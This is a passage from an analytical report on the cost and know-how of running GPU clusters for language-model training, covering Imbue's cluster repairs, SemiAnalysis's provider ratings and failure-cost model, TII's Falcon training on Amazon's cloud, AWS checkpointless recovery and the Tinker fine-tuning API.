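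Next, each machine had to run GPU jobs on its own. Imbue saw in the system logs that some internal links were running at a quarter of their proper width. After a firmware update, about a quarter of the machines still needed their internal cables reseated. The cables were fragile and sat between the GPUs and the casing, so Imbue suspects that people had knocked them loose during other repairs. Albrecht credits staff from Dell, Nvidia and H5 with much of this physical work. Dell also helped Imbue use new firmware to fix several rarer faults, including drives that froze the whole machine.

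The network had worse problems. Imbue used InfiniBand, a fast type of network managed by one central program, which at first couldn't detect any of the 320 switches. After data-centre staff confirmed that the switches were on and connected, Imbue checked the wiring list and found that a mistake in the top level of the design had produced eight networks with no route between them. On-site staff presumably did the rewiring, and Imbue added checks that the cables matched the corrected design. It isn't clear who made the mistake, and Imbue itself had helped plan the network.

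Once the switches were connected, almost every port reported overheating, although no data was passing through. The data-centre staff helped trace this to gaps between the switches, which let hot air flow back to the front, and found a workaround. This was probably the clearest case of a supplier's experience saving Imbue time.

Many links also kept cutting out, but only under load. Data-centre staff cleaned and reseated the ones that raised alerts, and Imbue switched off those that needed new parts. To find the rest, Imbue wrote a program that pushed as much data as possible through every port at once. An ordinary communication test would have missed some faults, because it keeps part of the traffic inside each machine. Some switches crashed while Imbue's program was running. Imbue disabled every port that failed or handed it over for repair.

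Imbue's guide gives a rule of thumb that about 3% of machines break each week in a cluster of the newest hardware, or about 15 machines in a cluster of this size. Albrecht later said the figure came from other operators and that Imbue's own rate was quite a bit lower. Failures were concentrated in a few machines that kept breaking until someone repaired them properly, much as in the Korean run described earlier. Imbue built up a set of machines it knew to be reliable and kept 10–20% more of them than a run needed. When a run crashed, its software tested all the available machines and relaunched the job on the healthiest ones.

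Suppliers could do less about faults in the training software. Some runs gradually slowed, then recovered after a restart. Imbue traced this to the automatic clearing of unused memory, which happened at different times in hundreds of processes, so the rest kept waiting for whichever one was clearing its memory. It fixed the problem by making them all clear memory at the same time. Jonathan Frankle, chief AI scientist at the data company Databricks, said in the same interview that his team had seen the same problem and already had a fix. Databricks sold training software and services based on such lessons, so a customer might never have noticed the problem.

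### How much the two accounts can prove

Imbue says its suppliers did most of the physical repairs and firmware changes, while its own staff did most of the diagnosis. Its infrastructure team had three to six people. Albrecht argues that a customer of an ordinary cloud provider can't see why a machine failed and can only restart it and hope it works, whereas Imbue could call Dell directly and work with them to debug the fault. Imbue concluded that full control of its infrastructure was critical.

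It may be right, but it never tried the alternative. Frankle's team usually worked through cloud providers because it thought there would otherwise be too much to handle. He still ended up asking providers about cable batches, firmware and power contracts. His experience supports Albrecht's view that a customer with a large job can't ignore the hardware, but it shows that a company can train large models without dealing directly with Dell.

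Neither start-up has a comparison group, such as a similar team with the same chips and more help. Both accounts are self-reports by teams that succeeded. Start-ups that gave up on their clusters had less reason to write guides, so these two cases probably make coping look easier for a small team than it was. Tay was also comparing his providers with Google, which would make almost any of them look bad, and Imbue was publicly thanking companies it still worked with.

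The accounts are more reliable about which faults occurred than about how much the suppliers' help was worth. Neither company reported its goodput, so there is no way to calculate θ or how much computer time better suppliers would have saved. The training results don't settle this either. Imbue's *Training a 70B model from scratch* describes a 70-billion-parameter model that about a dozen people trained on 2 trillion tokens, with no loss spikes. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of reasoning tests, but Imbue had fine-tuned it for those tests, and GPT-4o had no such tuning. The cluster did work well enough to finish a serious run.

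### What the published scripts changed

Imbue kept its model private but released many of its infrastructure scripts. Its *Training Infrastructure Scripts* include tests of GPUs, disks and network links, the program that loads every port, and another that reads the network's event log and selects ports to disable. Imbue also published a modified version of Nvidia's communication library that makes it easier to see which machine made a job hang.

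The guide explains how to interpret the tools' findings. If a run starts at less than a tenth of its expected speed and stays there, the likely cause is a network hardware fault such as a dead switch. A steady 30% can mean that one machine has the wrong setting for direct communication between GPUs, and 60–80% usually means degraded network links. An experienced engineer might know these patterns without having written them down.

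Another example is a method for finding one bad machine among 48. The team runs small jobs on six groups of eight machines, then regroups the machines into eight groups of six and repeats the test. If one job fails in each round, the machine that was in both failing groups is probably the bad one. The method takes 14 small jobs, and the team doesn't need to know what is wrong with the machine.

Imbue thus made part of its operating experience available as free text and code. A newcomer or a rival could download it instead of buying it from a supplier or learning it during an expensive run. Lepton AI, another infrastructure company, kept a copy of the scripts. Providers have since added similar checks to their services. Google Cloud's *Test clusters* explains how to install the company's published health scanner, and Lambda's *Health checks* describes tests that run on idle GPUs and trigger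 repairs automatically. These may owe nothing to Imbue, since large operators had their own checks, but they leave customers with less to build.

### What a reader of the scripts would still lack

Imbue couldn't share one important script, which Dell wrote to check the speed and width of the links inside each machine. The kind of fault it detects affected about a quarter of the machines. Readers of the guide would know that the problem exists but would have to write their own test or get one from the manufacturer.

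The rest isn't ready to use either. Albrecht said the scripts were somewhat special-purpose and that other teams would still need their own systems for managing machines and collecting logs. One check compares every message a machine produces at start-up with a list of messages Imbue considers normal. A team with different hardware has to rebuild that list and decide which unfamiliar messages matter. A team that has never run a cluster has little of the absorptive capacity this requires.

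The scripts also don't repair anything. Imbue's checks were useful because people on site could reseat a cable and engineers at Dell could change the firmware. A customer whose provider answers support requests with canned responses may be able to prove that a machine is faulty and still wait weeks for a replacement.

Frankle asked how much Imbue could reuse if it built another H100 cluster in a different data centre with machines from another manufacturer. Albrecht thought most of it would apply and the work would go much faster. But he expected the next cluster to be ten times as big and use a different chip, and he wouldn't predict how much would carry over. Written experience goes out of date just as a supplier's does, and a reader may not notice because an old script can still run and report no problems.

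A reader would also lack a supplier that had been through the process. Voltage Park gained experience from working with Imbue and later advertised clusters of 64 to 4,088 H100s, the upper limit being the size of Imbue's. In *Voltage Park*, a later review of the company, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe a turnaround and say their verdict would have been much different in 2023 or 2024. Imbue was not solely responsible for that, but in this case much of the experience passed from the buyer to the supplier, and later customers could benefit from it by renting from Voltage Park.

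## What a better cloud operator saves: a 2026 cost model

Reka and Imbue couldn't say how much better suppliers would have saved them, because neither had anything to compare with. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI data centres, published a model that estimates the full cost of doing the same work with three kinds of cloud provider (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026, *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*). In the model, a good provider is roughly 5–15% cheaper than a mediocre one for large training jobs at the same price per chip-hour. For work that fits on a single machine, there is almost no difference.

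### How SemiAnalysis rates providers

The model's categories come from ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating system for companies that rent out clusters. According to *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*, SemiAnalysis staff run real workloads on each provider's machines, read the provider's documentation and collect feedback from customers. The November 2025 edition, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), reviewed 84 providers against ten criteria, including reliability, monitoring, networking, security and price, and drew on interviews with more than 140 users. The best providers get a platinum, gold, silver or bronze rating. Ratings are relative, so a provider can drop a tier because its rivals improved.

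Providers differed widely even on simple tasks. Downloading a standard 22-gigabyte software package took less than 10 seconds at the best provider and more than four minutes at many bronze ones. The delay itself costs little, but SemiAnalysis thinks a provider that gets the basics wrong will almost certainly fail at a training run lasting weeks. That is plausible, but the tests can't confirm it, because they lasted only about five days per provider and SemiAnalysis says it can't measure reliability at scale over time.

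Before testing providers, SemiAnalysis sent them its criteria, and some then installed Slurm, a standard program for assigning jobs to machines, for the first time about a week before handing over a cluster. These companies were offering managed clusters but had less experience with the basic software than many of their customers. Experience was also specific to the hardware. Providers that rented out both Nvidia and AMD chips ran their AMD clusters much worse, often without detailed monitoring or automatic repairs.

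Providers differed most in how they handled simulated hardware failures. In tests that Nanos, Shan and Cheang describe, Amazon's system identified these failures in under two minutes and replaced the machines in under 20 minutes. Radiant, a smaller provider, had neither sent an alert nor replaced the machine 18 hours after a simulated failure.

The new edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), came out in September 2026. It covers 77 providers and gives medals to 19, down from 37. *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave* (Scott, 2026) describes one of the edition's tests, in which SemiAnalysis caused a fault in a rack of Nvidia chips at the provider Nebius. Nebius's system flagged the fault at once and restored the server in 8 hours and 40 minutes without human help. Other racks of the same type needed someone to intervene.

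Each provider in the April model is a blend of several companies. The gold-tier provider blends Nebius, Fluidstack and Crusoe, and the hyperscaler blends Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The silver-tier provider blends nine neoclouds, including Lambda and Imbue's supplier Voltage Park. By September, Nebius had risen to platinum, Crusoe had dropped to bronze, and Fluidstack was "unavailable", a label for services that SemiAnalysis can't test. So the gold tier is better understood as a set of assumptions about good service than as a group of companies that a buyer could go to today.

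SemiAnalysis also has a financial interest in this market. It sells data on chip rental prices and a cost model of the industry, the *AI Cloud TCO Model*. It also rates quality, so it benefits if buyers think quality matters. Its founder, Dylan Patel, has disclosed a personal investment in Fluidstack, according to Scott. In the first edition of ClusterMAX, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) stated that no payment from clients was or would be related to the ratings.

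Nebius, one of the rated companies, commissioned a version of the cost model from SemiAnalysis. Nebius' *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* presents that study, in which the company was the cheapest provider for all three workloads. But the study found silver-tier providers only 4–8% more expensive at an equal chip price, whereas the April article puts the penalty as high as 15%, so sponsorship doesn't seem to have exaggerated the penalty. The difference does suggest that the results depend heavily on the inputs.

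### The cost of a cluster and the cost of a failure

The model adds up eight monthly costs:

total cost = chips + storage + network + control machines + support + lost time + set-up + debugging

The first five appear on the provider's bill. Lost time is the value of paid chip-hours that produce nothing useful. Set-up and debugging cover the customer's engineers and the cluster time they use to tune the system or look for faults.

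The model spreads the cost of set-up over the length of the contract. A month of tuning adds about 3% to the chip cost of a three-year lease but a third to that of a three-month lease. A newcomer that wants a cluster for a single run therefore has more reason than a long-term customer to pay for a supplier that delivers it ready to use.

How much time a failure wastes depends on how the job recovers. For a job that restarts from a checkpoint on a hot spare, the formula is

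cost of lost time = F · P · [J · (d + c/2 + s) + B · r]

The terms are:

- F is the number of failures in a month.
- P is the price of a chip-hour.
- J is the number of chips in the job. They all stop, or repeat old work, after a failure.
- d is the time it takes to notice the failure.
- c is the time between checkpoints. A failure can come at any point between two of them, so on average the job loses half the interval.
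- s is the time it takes to start the job again.
- B is the number of chips that go out of service together, called the blast radius. It is 8 for an ordinary server and 64 for the rack-sized Nvidia systems in the model.
- r is the time it takes to repair or replace them.

Without a hot spare, the whole job waits for the repair instead of only the B broken chips, so r is multiplied by J instead of B. In a 4,096-chip job on ordinary servers, that makes an hour of repair time 512 times as expensive. Nanos and colleagues report that experienced providers of large clusters keep 2–6% of their machines as spares.

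A third version of the formula covers fault-tolerant software, which lets a job continue without going back to a checkpoint. This version replaces c/2 + s with the time needed to switch to a spare.

The formula depends on the experience of both the provider and the customer. The provider largely determines the failure rate and the repair time, and the customer decides how often to save and which recovery software to use. Either can shorten the time it takes to notice a failure, since a customer with good monitoring doesn't have to wait for the provider to notice it.

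### A large pretraining run

The first scenario has a cluster of 5,184 Nvidia GB300 chips, 4,096 of which run one pretraining job. Every provider charges $4 per chip-hour. The model assumes one failure per 25,000 chip-hours at the gold-tier provider and the hyperscaler, and one per 15,000 at the silver-tier provider. Across the whole cluster, that comes to 149 interruptions a month at each of the first two and 249 at the silver-tier provider, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, an online version of the model.

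| Scenario | Result | Gold-tier | Hyperscaler | Silver-tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: 4,096 of 5,184 chips on one job | Time lost | 6.14% | 10.53% | 20.91% |
| | Relative total cost, equal chip price | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Research: 64-chip jobs on 2,048 chips | Time lost | 0.23% to 0.96% across the three | | |
| | Relative total cost, typical market prices | 1.00 | 1.61 | 1.15 |

The chips alone cost about $15 million a month, so the silver-tier provider's 15% penalty is more than $2 million a month. Most of this penalty comes from lost time, set-up and storage. It is also roughly the most a gold-tier provider could add to its price before the silver-tier provider became the better deal. The best providers charge extra, so part of the saving goes to them.

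Most of the hyperscaler's extra 10% comes from support fees and a month-long paid trial, during which engineers tune the network. Little of it reflects how well the hyperscaler runs its machines, since its downtime in the model is almost the same as the gold-tier provider's. It loses more time overall because the model has its customer use Amazon's checkpointless training, which takes up chip memory and is assumed to slow the job by 5%. Nanos and colleagues call the engineering effort a critical assumption and base it on users' reports about Amazon's network in particular, so it may not be fair to the other three companies in the blend.

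A bigger problem with comparing gold and silver is that the gold-tier customer has fault-tolerant software, while the silver-tier customer restarts from checkpoints. If the gold-tier customer also restarted from hourly checkpoints, its loss would be about 15% under the formula. By that estimate, the fault-tolerant software avoids more than half of the time lost, and the customer could probably have used it with another provider.

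The silver-tier figure doesn't follow from the stated inputs either. The article assumes it takes an hour to notice a failure and 15 minutes to restart the job. In the formula, those two delays take up more than 34% of the time, before counting any repeated work. The formula gives the published 20.91% if each failure stops the job for 45 minutes in total. The online calculator's pre-filled inputs for a cluster and job of the same size give different results, 13.52% for gold and 28.35% for silver. The providers rank the same each time, but the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

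Fault-tolerant software is one way to buy operating experience, since it packages what its developers learned about recovery. The main free option is TorchFT, from the team behind the PyTorch framework. In early tests by Nanos and colleagues, it slowed jobs by more than 10%. Clockwork sells TorchPass, which avoids the slowdown but needs idle spare machines. Nanos and colleagues tried TorchPass on only eight machines, so its performance at 4,096 chips is an assumption. They conclude that fault-tolerant training is still mostly available to leading AI companies and to customers willing to pay for a licence.

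### The same operators with small and large jobs

The research scenario tests the operator more cleanly, because every customer restarts from hourly checkpoints. The cluster has 2,048 Nvidia B200 chips, and the average job uses 64. The silver-tier provider is again 15% more expensive, but mainly because of storage. Time lost to failures is below 1% at every provider.

Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the published loss for the better operator, 0.23% of the cluster's time. In a 720-hour month, 2,048 chips run for about 1.47 million chip-hours. At one failure per 25,000 chip-hours, that is 59 failures. Each failure takes 55 minutes from a 64-chip job: 15 before anyone notices, 30 of repeated work on average, and 10 to restart. That is about 59 chip-hours, and the broken server loses another 2 while it waits 15 minutes for a replacement. The monthly total is about 3,600 chip-hours, or 0.24%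 of the cluster's time.

SemiAnalysis didn't publish a result for one job that fills 80% of the same cluster, so we calculated it in the last row of the table below. We used 1,638 chips in the formula instead of 64 and left everything else unchanged. The result assumes that both operators have a hot spare ready.

| | Better operator | Worse operator |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours between failures | 25,000 | 15,000 |
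| Failures a month | 59 | 98 |
| Time to notice | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Repeated work, on average | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time to restart | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time lost with 64-chip jobs | 0.24% | 0.80% |
| Time lost with one 1,638-chip job | 6.0% | 19.2% |

An operator's skill matters most for the largest runs. The worse operator loses about three times as much time with both small jobs and one large job. With small jobs, the gap is about half a percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice. It grows to 13 points with one large job because each failure stops 26 times as many chips.

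These percentages are shares of the large job's time. They would be about 5% and 15% of the whole cluster's time, because some failures hit chips that the job isn't using. If the worse operator has no hot spare and the job waits an hour for each repair, the job's loss rises from 19% to 30%.

Detecting failures late does more damage than having more of them. If the worse operator's customer spotted each failure within 15 minutes, its loss would fall from 19% to 11%, even with the higher failure rate. This is encouraging for a newcomer, because customers can build good monitoring themselves, as Reka and Imbue did.

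The operator's quality matters much less for inference, which is running a finished model to answer users' requests. In SemiAnalysis's third scenario, each job runs on one 8-chip server, and other servers take over its requests if it fails. The silver-tier provider takes eight hours to repair a server, but this affects only about 0.5% of the total cost. Companies that serve models can therefore rent spare capacity from weak operators worldwide. A supplier with many satisfied inference customers may still be a poor choice for a large training run.

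### How realistic the failure rates are

Nanos and colleagues based their inputs on tests and interviews, and were still asking customers for real failure data when they published. Some companies have released figures that can be converted to the same unit. Meta's Llama 3 run had roughly one unplanned interruption per 50,000 chip-hours, and Reflection had one per 29,000 on newer hardware. Meta's latest figures come from Prometheus, a cluster of several hundred thousand chips that it used to train its Muse models. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports one interruption per 47,000 chip-hours during training, and one per more than 54,000 after later fixes. Nebius advertises one interruption per 167,000 chip-hours on a cluster of 3,000 chips.

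The companies count failures differently, and Nebius is describing its own product. Still, 25,000 looks pessimistic for a good operator, except perhaps on new hardware. If both of the model's operators were twice as reliable, the large job would lose about 3% instead of 6% with the better operator, and about 10% instead of 19% with the worse one.

Other assumptions seem too optimistic. In the model, the gold-tier customer has 32 spare chips, or 0.62% of the cluster. *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta* (ServerNews, 2026) reported, based on Meta's own information, that more than 11% of the chips at Prometheus had failed or were idle in reserve. The model also assumes that the gold-tier provider replaces a broken machine in 15 minutes, which is reasonable while spares last. But if they ran out and each repair took 8 hours and 40 minutes, as at Nebius, the gold-tier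 loss in the pretraining scenario would rise from about 6% to more than 8%.

Meta's overall result is a useful check on the total. Lee and colleagues report goodput of more than 85% for pretraining, so even one of the world's most experienced operators may have lost up to 15% of its time. Meta's jobs were probably much larger than 4,096 chips, so a 6% loss on the smaller job is believable, but a newcomer shouldn't count on it.

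### What weak operations cost a newcomer

If the 1,638-chip job would take 90 days without failures, it takes about 96 days with the better operator and about 111 with the worse one. The extra two weeks or so cost about $1.5 million for the job's own chips at $2.40 per chip-hour, the research scenario's price for neoclouds. That price dates from August 2025, and rents have risen since. The extra cost would hurt a small start-up, but a large company or a government could easily pay it.

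Once a run works, poor operations are a weak barrier to entry for a buyer with plenty of money. The buyer can wait a little longer, or rent about a sixth more chips to finish at nearly the same time. A buyer that can't get more chips has to accept the delay on this run and on every later one until its operations improve.

They may improve quickly. Reflection's fixes during its run cut its lost time from about 27% to 8%, a bigger difference than that between the worse and better operators in the model. Reflection's engineers were unusually capable, but the short final stretch of their run suggests that a good team can make up for a mediocre supplier within weeks. A team that learns more slowly would gain more from paying for a better supplier.

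The cost model can't estimate how often newcomers fail altogether, because it assumes that every job eventually resumes and finishes. The formula has no term for a run that diverges beyond rescue or produces a bad model. A team that chooses the wrong data mix could waste its entire budget even with the best operator. The cost model also assumes that engineers find the faults they look for, and that all the clusters reach similar network performance after enough tuning. Of the five layers, it covers the hardware, the cluster software and the recovery part of the training framework, but it leaves out almost all decisions made during a run.

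The model also excludes bad operators. Its silver-tier provider is a company SemiAnalysis considers adequate, while many of the companies it reviewed earned no medal at all. During its first weeks, Reka's worst cluster had at least one machine failure per 560 chip-hours. At that rate, a 1,638-chip job would fail about every 20 minutes and rarely reach its next hourly checkpoint. The buyer would pay for the full cluster and get almost no training done.

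A careful buyer can avoid such a supplier by testing the cluster first or talking to earlier customers, if it has other suppliers to choose from. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse wrote in September 2026 that the supply of GPUs had "gone to zero", and a newcomer without a long-term contract may have to take whatever cluster it can get.

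## Managed training: Falcon on Amazon's cloud and the newer training services

With the Falcon language models, a newcomer paid for a managed service and produced a leading model. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the research arm of a government council in Abu Dhabi, trained them on Amazon's cloud in 2022–23. It started writing its training code in August 2022, and by May 2023 its Falcon-40B topped a public ranking of open models. Amazon supplied the chips and a service to run them. Most of the people who knew how to train a large model came from another supplier, a small French company.

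### Falcon on SageMaker

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes three models, named after their size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). TII trained Falcon-40B on 1 trillion tokens with 384 Nvidia A100 chips. It trained Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 chips, using more than 15 times as much computation as for Falcon-40B.

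Falcon-40B led the ranking kept by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ahead of Meta's LLaMA-65B. Almazrouei and colleagues claimed that Falcon-180B was one of the three best language models in the world, along with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. Their evidence was reasonable but narrow. Falcon-180B averaged 99.5% of PaLM-2 Large's score on a set of standard language tasks, and scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a few others.

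TII used SageMaker Training, which creates a temporary cluster for each job. *Technology Innovation Institute trains the state-of-the-art Falcon LLM 40B foundation model*, a post by Almazrouei and two Amazon employees, explains that TII specified the machines and supplied the code, while Amazon set up the cluster. Amazon billed by the second, so TII didn't pay for chips between jobs. TII also used the service to prepare the training data, in one case on 257 machines with 18,504 virtual processors in total.

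Amazon's monitoring tool raised an alarm when a job's use of chips or memory fell below a threshold TII had set. Sometimes a job looked busy but had stopped making progress, so TII wrote a small program that read the job's logs and shut the job down if necessary. TII also wrote its own tool for launching jobs and software for reading data from Amazon's storage.

### What TII still had to build

The largest system TII built was Gigatron, the software that split the model across chips. Almazrouei and colleagues found the open-source frameworks of the time too limited. Amazon's network made splitting the model harder because it gave each chip 50 gigabits per second, compared with 200 in the best clusters, and the popular, simple way of dividing a model scaled poorly on it.

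Gigatron split each layer's calculations across the 8 chips in a machine, spread successive layers over 8 machines, and ran 64 copies of this arrangement on different text, using all 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 chips. Chips that exchange a lot of data should be close together on the network, but Amazon didn't tell customers where their machines were. TII had to work this out by measuring the speed between every pair of machines. The 512 machines formed 130,816 pairs, which would have taken too long to test one at a time, so TII tested 256 pairs at once and finished in 511 rounds.

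Amazon also gave TII a new, anonymous selection of machines every time the run restarted, so TII couldn't keep a list of the ones that had failed before. Such a list would have been valuable, because Imbue and the Korean team both found that a few bad machines caused a large share of their trouble. Instead, TII had to test every machine at each start by running large calculations and simple communication checks. Most of its hardware failures came from corrupted GPU memory, which didn't always produce an error code.

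In both cases Amazon presumably had the information that TII was trying to reconstruct. A supplier with plenty of operating experience can still pass on little of it, because its service hides the details from customers.

Amazon may not have had better training code to offer than TII's own. In tests in late 2022, TII reached 166 trillion operations per second per chip on a 147-billion-parameter model. Almazrouei describes this as one of the fastest known results in any cloud at the time. A buyer in 2026 would have less to build, since free frameworks have improved and providers sell equivalents of many of the health checks that TII wrote.

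TII had much less trouble with loss spikes than the K2 team did. It had nine while training Falcon-40B and Falcon-180B. Each time, it went back to the last checkpoint before the spike and skipped 1 billion tokens, much as Google had done with PaLM. Partway through the Falcon-180B run, TII also lowered the limit on the size of each update to make training more stable. So a team can write simple rules for some of the decisions it makes during a run, at least if the run is as stable as Falcon's.

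### Where the staff had learned the work

In December 2021, TII had signed an agreement with LightOn, a Paris start-up. TII (2021) said it would use LightOn's know-how in large language models to build its own expertise, starting with an Arabic model. It released that model, Noor, in April 2022, so Falcon was not its first large language model.

Almazrouei and colleagues credit Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow with Gigatron. They credit the same two and Julien Launay with pretraining and checking the hardware. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) lists LightOn as the affiliation of all three. TII's own staff contributed heavily to the data.

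LightOn's staff had relevant experience. Pannier joined the company in 2021 to help scale up its language models, according to the conference biography *Baptiste Pannier*. Hesslow and Launay, two of the people who led Falcon-40B's training, had helped design BLOOM, an open multilingual model, as Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* BLOOM's developers trained it for about 3.5 months on 384 A100s, with four spare machines, in a French public supercomputer rather than a commercial cloud, according to *BLOOM* (2022). Falcon-40B used the same number of A100s.

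TII's success with Falcon is weak evidence that a managed service can replace experienced staff, because TII had both. The LightOn group worked on Falcon directly, so nearly all of their experience carried over to the project. No one can separate Amazon's contribution from theirs. TII did thank Amazon's team for making the move to 4,096 chips possible, and named one engineer, Olivier Cruchant.

Several members of the group moved to Hugging Face in summer 2023 and left that autumn to found Adaptive ML, a company that helps businesses tune models, according to French Tech Journal's *Seed Of The Week*. The founders included Pannier, Hesslow, Launay and Cruchant. Kahn (2024), in *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup*, reports that Adaptive raised $20 million. Within about a year of the start of training, TII had lost everyone it credited with pretraining, and Amazon had lost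 the engineer who had helped them.

TII has continued to release models. Falcon 2, from 2024, has 11 billion parameters and trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, according to AWS's *Falcon 2 11B is now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2024). Training it took about a tenth of the computation used for Falcon-180B. Zuo's *TII Falcon-H1 models now available on Amazon Bedrock Marketplace* lists six versions of the later Falcon-H1 family, with up to 34 billion parameters. Middle East AI News' *TII announces new Arabic AI model family* reports TII's claim that its Arabic version beat models twice as large on an Arabic ranking.

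These models are much smaller than Falcon-180B, but that doesn't prove TII became less capable, because small models are cheaper to use and a developer can train them on more data. TII clearly kept or hired enough experience to keep training new designs. It is harder to tell whether it could have repeated a 4,096-chip run without the LightOn group.

### How Amazon turned its own experience into a product

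A customer starting today can buy more of the software that TII had to write itself. In December 2025, AWS began selling checkpointless training, the recovery system it had developed for its own Nova models. The system is part of HyperPod, which Amazon presents as a product of the lessons from building Nova, according to a report from an AWS event by Classmethod, a Japanese IT company.

An ordinary restart is slow because its stages happen one after another while every chip waits. The job has to reconnect the chips, load the checkpoint and repeat lost steps. According to AWS's *Checkpointless training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, it also has to reload its training data, and its first new step is slow because the chips have to set up their memory again.

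Checkpointless training avoids most of this by keeping spare copies of the model's state in the memory of working chips. AWS's *In-process recovery and checkpointless training* and the post on HyperPod describe the recovery:

1. Before anything fails, the job keeps at least two full copies of the model's state, each spread over a different group of machines. Both copies receive the same updates, so they stay identical.
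2. When something fails, a controller stops the affected work throughout the cluster. If the chips were still calculating an update, the job returns to the start of that step. If they were already applying the update, the healthy machines finish it first.
3. The controller checks that a complete and consistent copy survives. If none does, the job loads an ordinary checkpoint from storage.
4. After a software fault, the failed process restarts where it is. If a machine has broken, a hot spare takes its place.
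5. The restarted process or new machine copies its part of the state from a healthy machine. The processes reconnect directly, without all contacting one central server, and reuse training data that is still in memory.
6. Training continues, having lost at most one step.

AWS gives conflicting accounts of what happens when a machine breaks. According to its post, a hot spare takes over without disrupting the training. But according to a table in its manual, a permanent hardware failure restarts the entire job, while according to the text beside the table, that happens only in catastrophes, such as several machines failing at once. Hardware caused most of the unplanned interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, so a buyer should find out which account is correct before relying on the service.

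AWS gives recovery times from three of its own tests:

| Test | Ordinary recovery | Checkpointless recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 70B on 16 chips | 5 min 10 s | 50 s |
| Pretraining Llama 3 70B on 256 chips | 4 min 52 s | 47 s |
| Internal model on 2,304 chips | 15–30 min | Under 2 min |

AWS also advertises a recovery time of 1 minute 45 seconds, compared with 15 minutes from a checkpoint. Nanos and colleagues confirmed the shorter time, but only with a simple job on four machines. AWS's method needs outside testing on large clusters, because ordinary recovery gets slower as a cluster grows and AWS has to show that its own doesn't.

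### What faster recovery costs

AWS estimates that each extra copy takes up about as much chip memory as a full checkpoint. A job that runs short of memory has to process smaller batches or divide the model differently, which usually slows it down. Nanos and colleagues assumed a 5% slowdown in their cost model.

At that price, the feature only makes sense for large jobs. With one failure per 25,000 chip-hours, a 2,304-chip job fails about every 11 hours. Recovering in 1 minute 45 seconds instead of 15 minutes saves about 13 minutes per failure. Compared with saving a checkpoint every 10 minutes, the feature also avoids repeating about 5 minutes of work each time. Together these save 2.8% of the job's time, less than the 5% cost. The saving equals the cost at about 4,100 chips, almost exactly the size of Falcon-180B's cluster, and rises to about 19% at 16,000 chips.

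The 5% figure may be too high for a large cluster, because more chips share the extra copy. The part of Falcon's training state that needs copying took 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a second copy of a 70-billion-parameter model's state would take almost 9 gigabytes per chip on 128 chips, which is a lot for a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A second copy of Falcon-180B's state would take only 0.7 gigabytes per chip on 4,096 chips. A newcomer with a few hundred chips may therefore gain little from the system.

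The service also has limits that money can't remove:

- It works only on Amazon's cloud, and only on clusters managed with Kubernetes, a common system for scheduling work on many machines.
- Full recovery from other machines' memory relies on NeMo, Nvidia's training framework. A team with its own framework, like TII's Gigatron, could use only some of the simpler parts without rewriting its code.
- AWS's *Checkpointless training in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* offers ready-made recipes for just two models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b and Meta's Llama 3 70b. Only the Llama recipe covers pretraining.

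The system can't undo a loss spike either. The copies of the model are identical, so if a spike damages one, it damages them all. The customer still needs ordinary checkpoints from before the spike, and someone has to decide which one to use.

According to AWS's *Introducing checkpointless and elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, AWS charges nothing extra for the feature, but Nanos and colleagues note that machines rented through SageMaker typically cost more than the same machines rented directly. For a customer whose job fits the supported set-up, θ could be close to 1 for recovery from failures. θ is probably near 0 for everything Amazon learned about training Nova itself.

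Amazon has started to sell some of that too. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* page describes Nova Forge, a programme that gives organisations access to Nova's training and lets them build custom models with Nova. Nova Forge may well help a customer get a good model, but the customer builds on Amazon's work without having to repeat it.

### What a Tinker customer does

Tinker, the training API from Thinking Machines, hides more than HyperPod does. To improve a model's answers to maths problems, for example, a customer's program uses Tinker's *sample* command to generate some answers, then marks them itself. It sends the answers and marks to *forward_backward*, which calculates how the model should change, and calls *optim_step* to make the change. The program repeats this many times and stores the result with *save_state*. The customer writes the marking code, chooses the problems and decides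 when to stop.

Thinking Machines runs the cluster, so a customer can switch from a small model to a very large one by changing one string in the code, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). A company training its own model could need weeks of work on a new cluster to make the same switch.

The small add-on that Tinker trains uses a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If a layer of the model contains a d × d grid of numbers W, LoRA replaces W with

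W + B·A

where B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is much smaller than d. Only A and B change during training. With d = 8,192, the width of Falcon-40B, the original grid has about 67 million numbers. If r = 32, the add-on has about 524,000, less than 1% as many.

Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, a profile for investors, lists Qwen3, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS and Kimi K2 among the open-weight models that Tinker has supported, and says Tinker added training on images in January 2026. The developer Simon Willison quotes Thinking Machines as saying that its own model, Inkling, isn't the strongest available but is a good base for customisation. LLM Reference's *Tinker*, a catalogue entry from late November 2026, includes a successor, Inkling 2 Mini, at $0.50 per million output tokens.

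### Why tuning teaches little about pretraining

Someone who has run hundreds of Tinker jobs has experience choosing examples, designing rewards and testing whether a model has improved. These skills also matter to a company that trains its own model, since it has to tune that model after pretraining. But they cover little of the work TII had to do before it had a pretrained model to tune.

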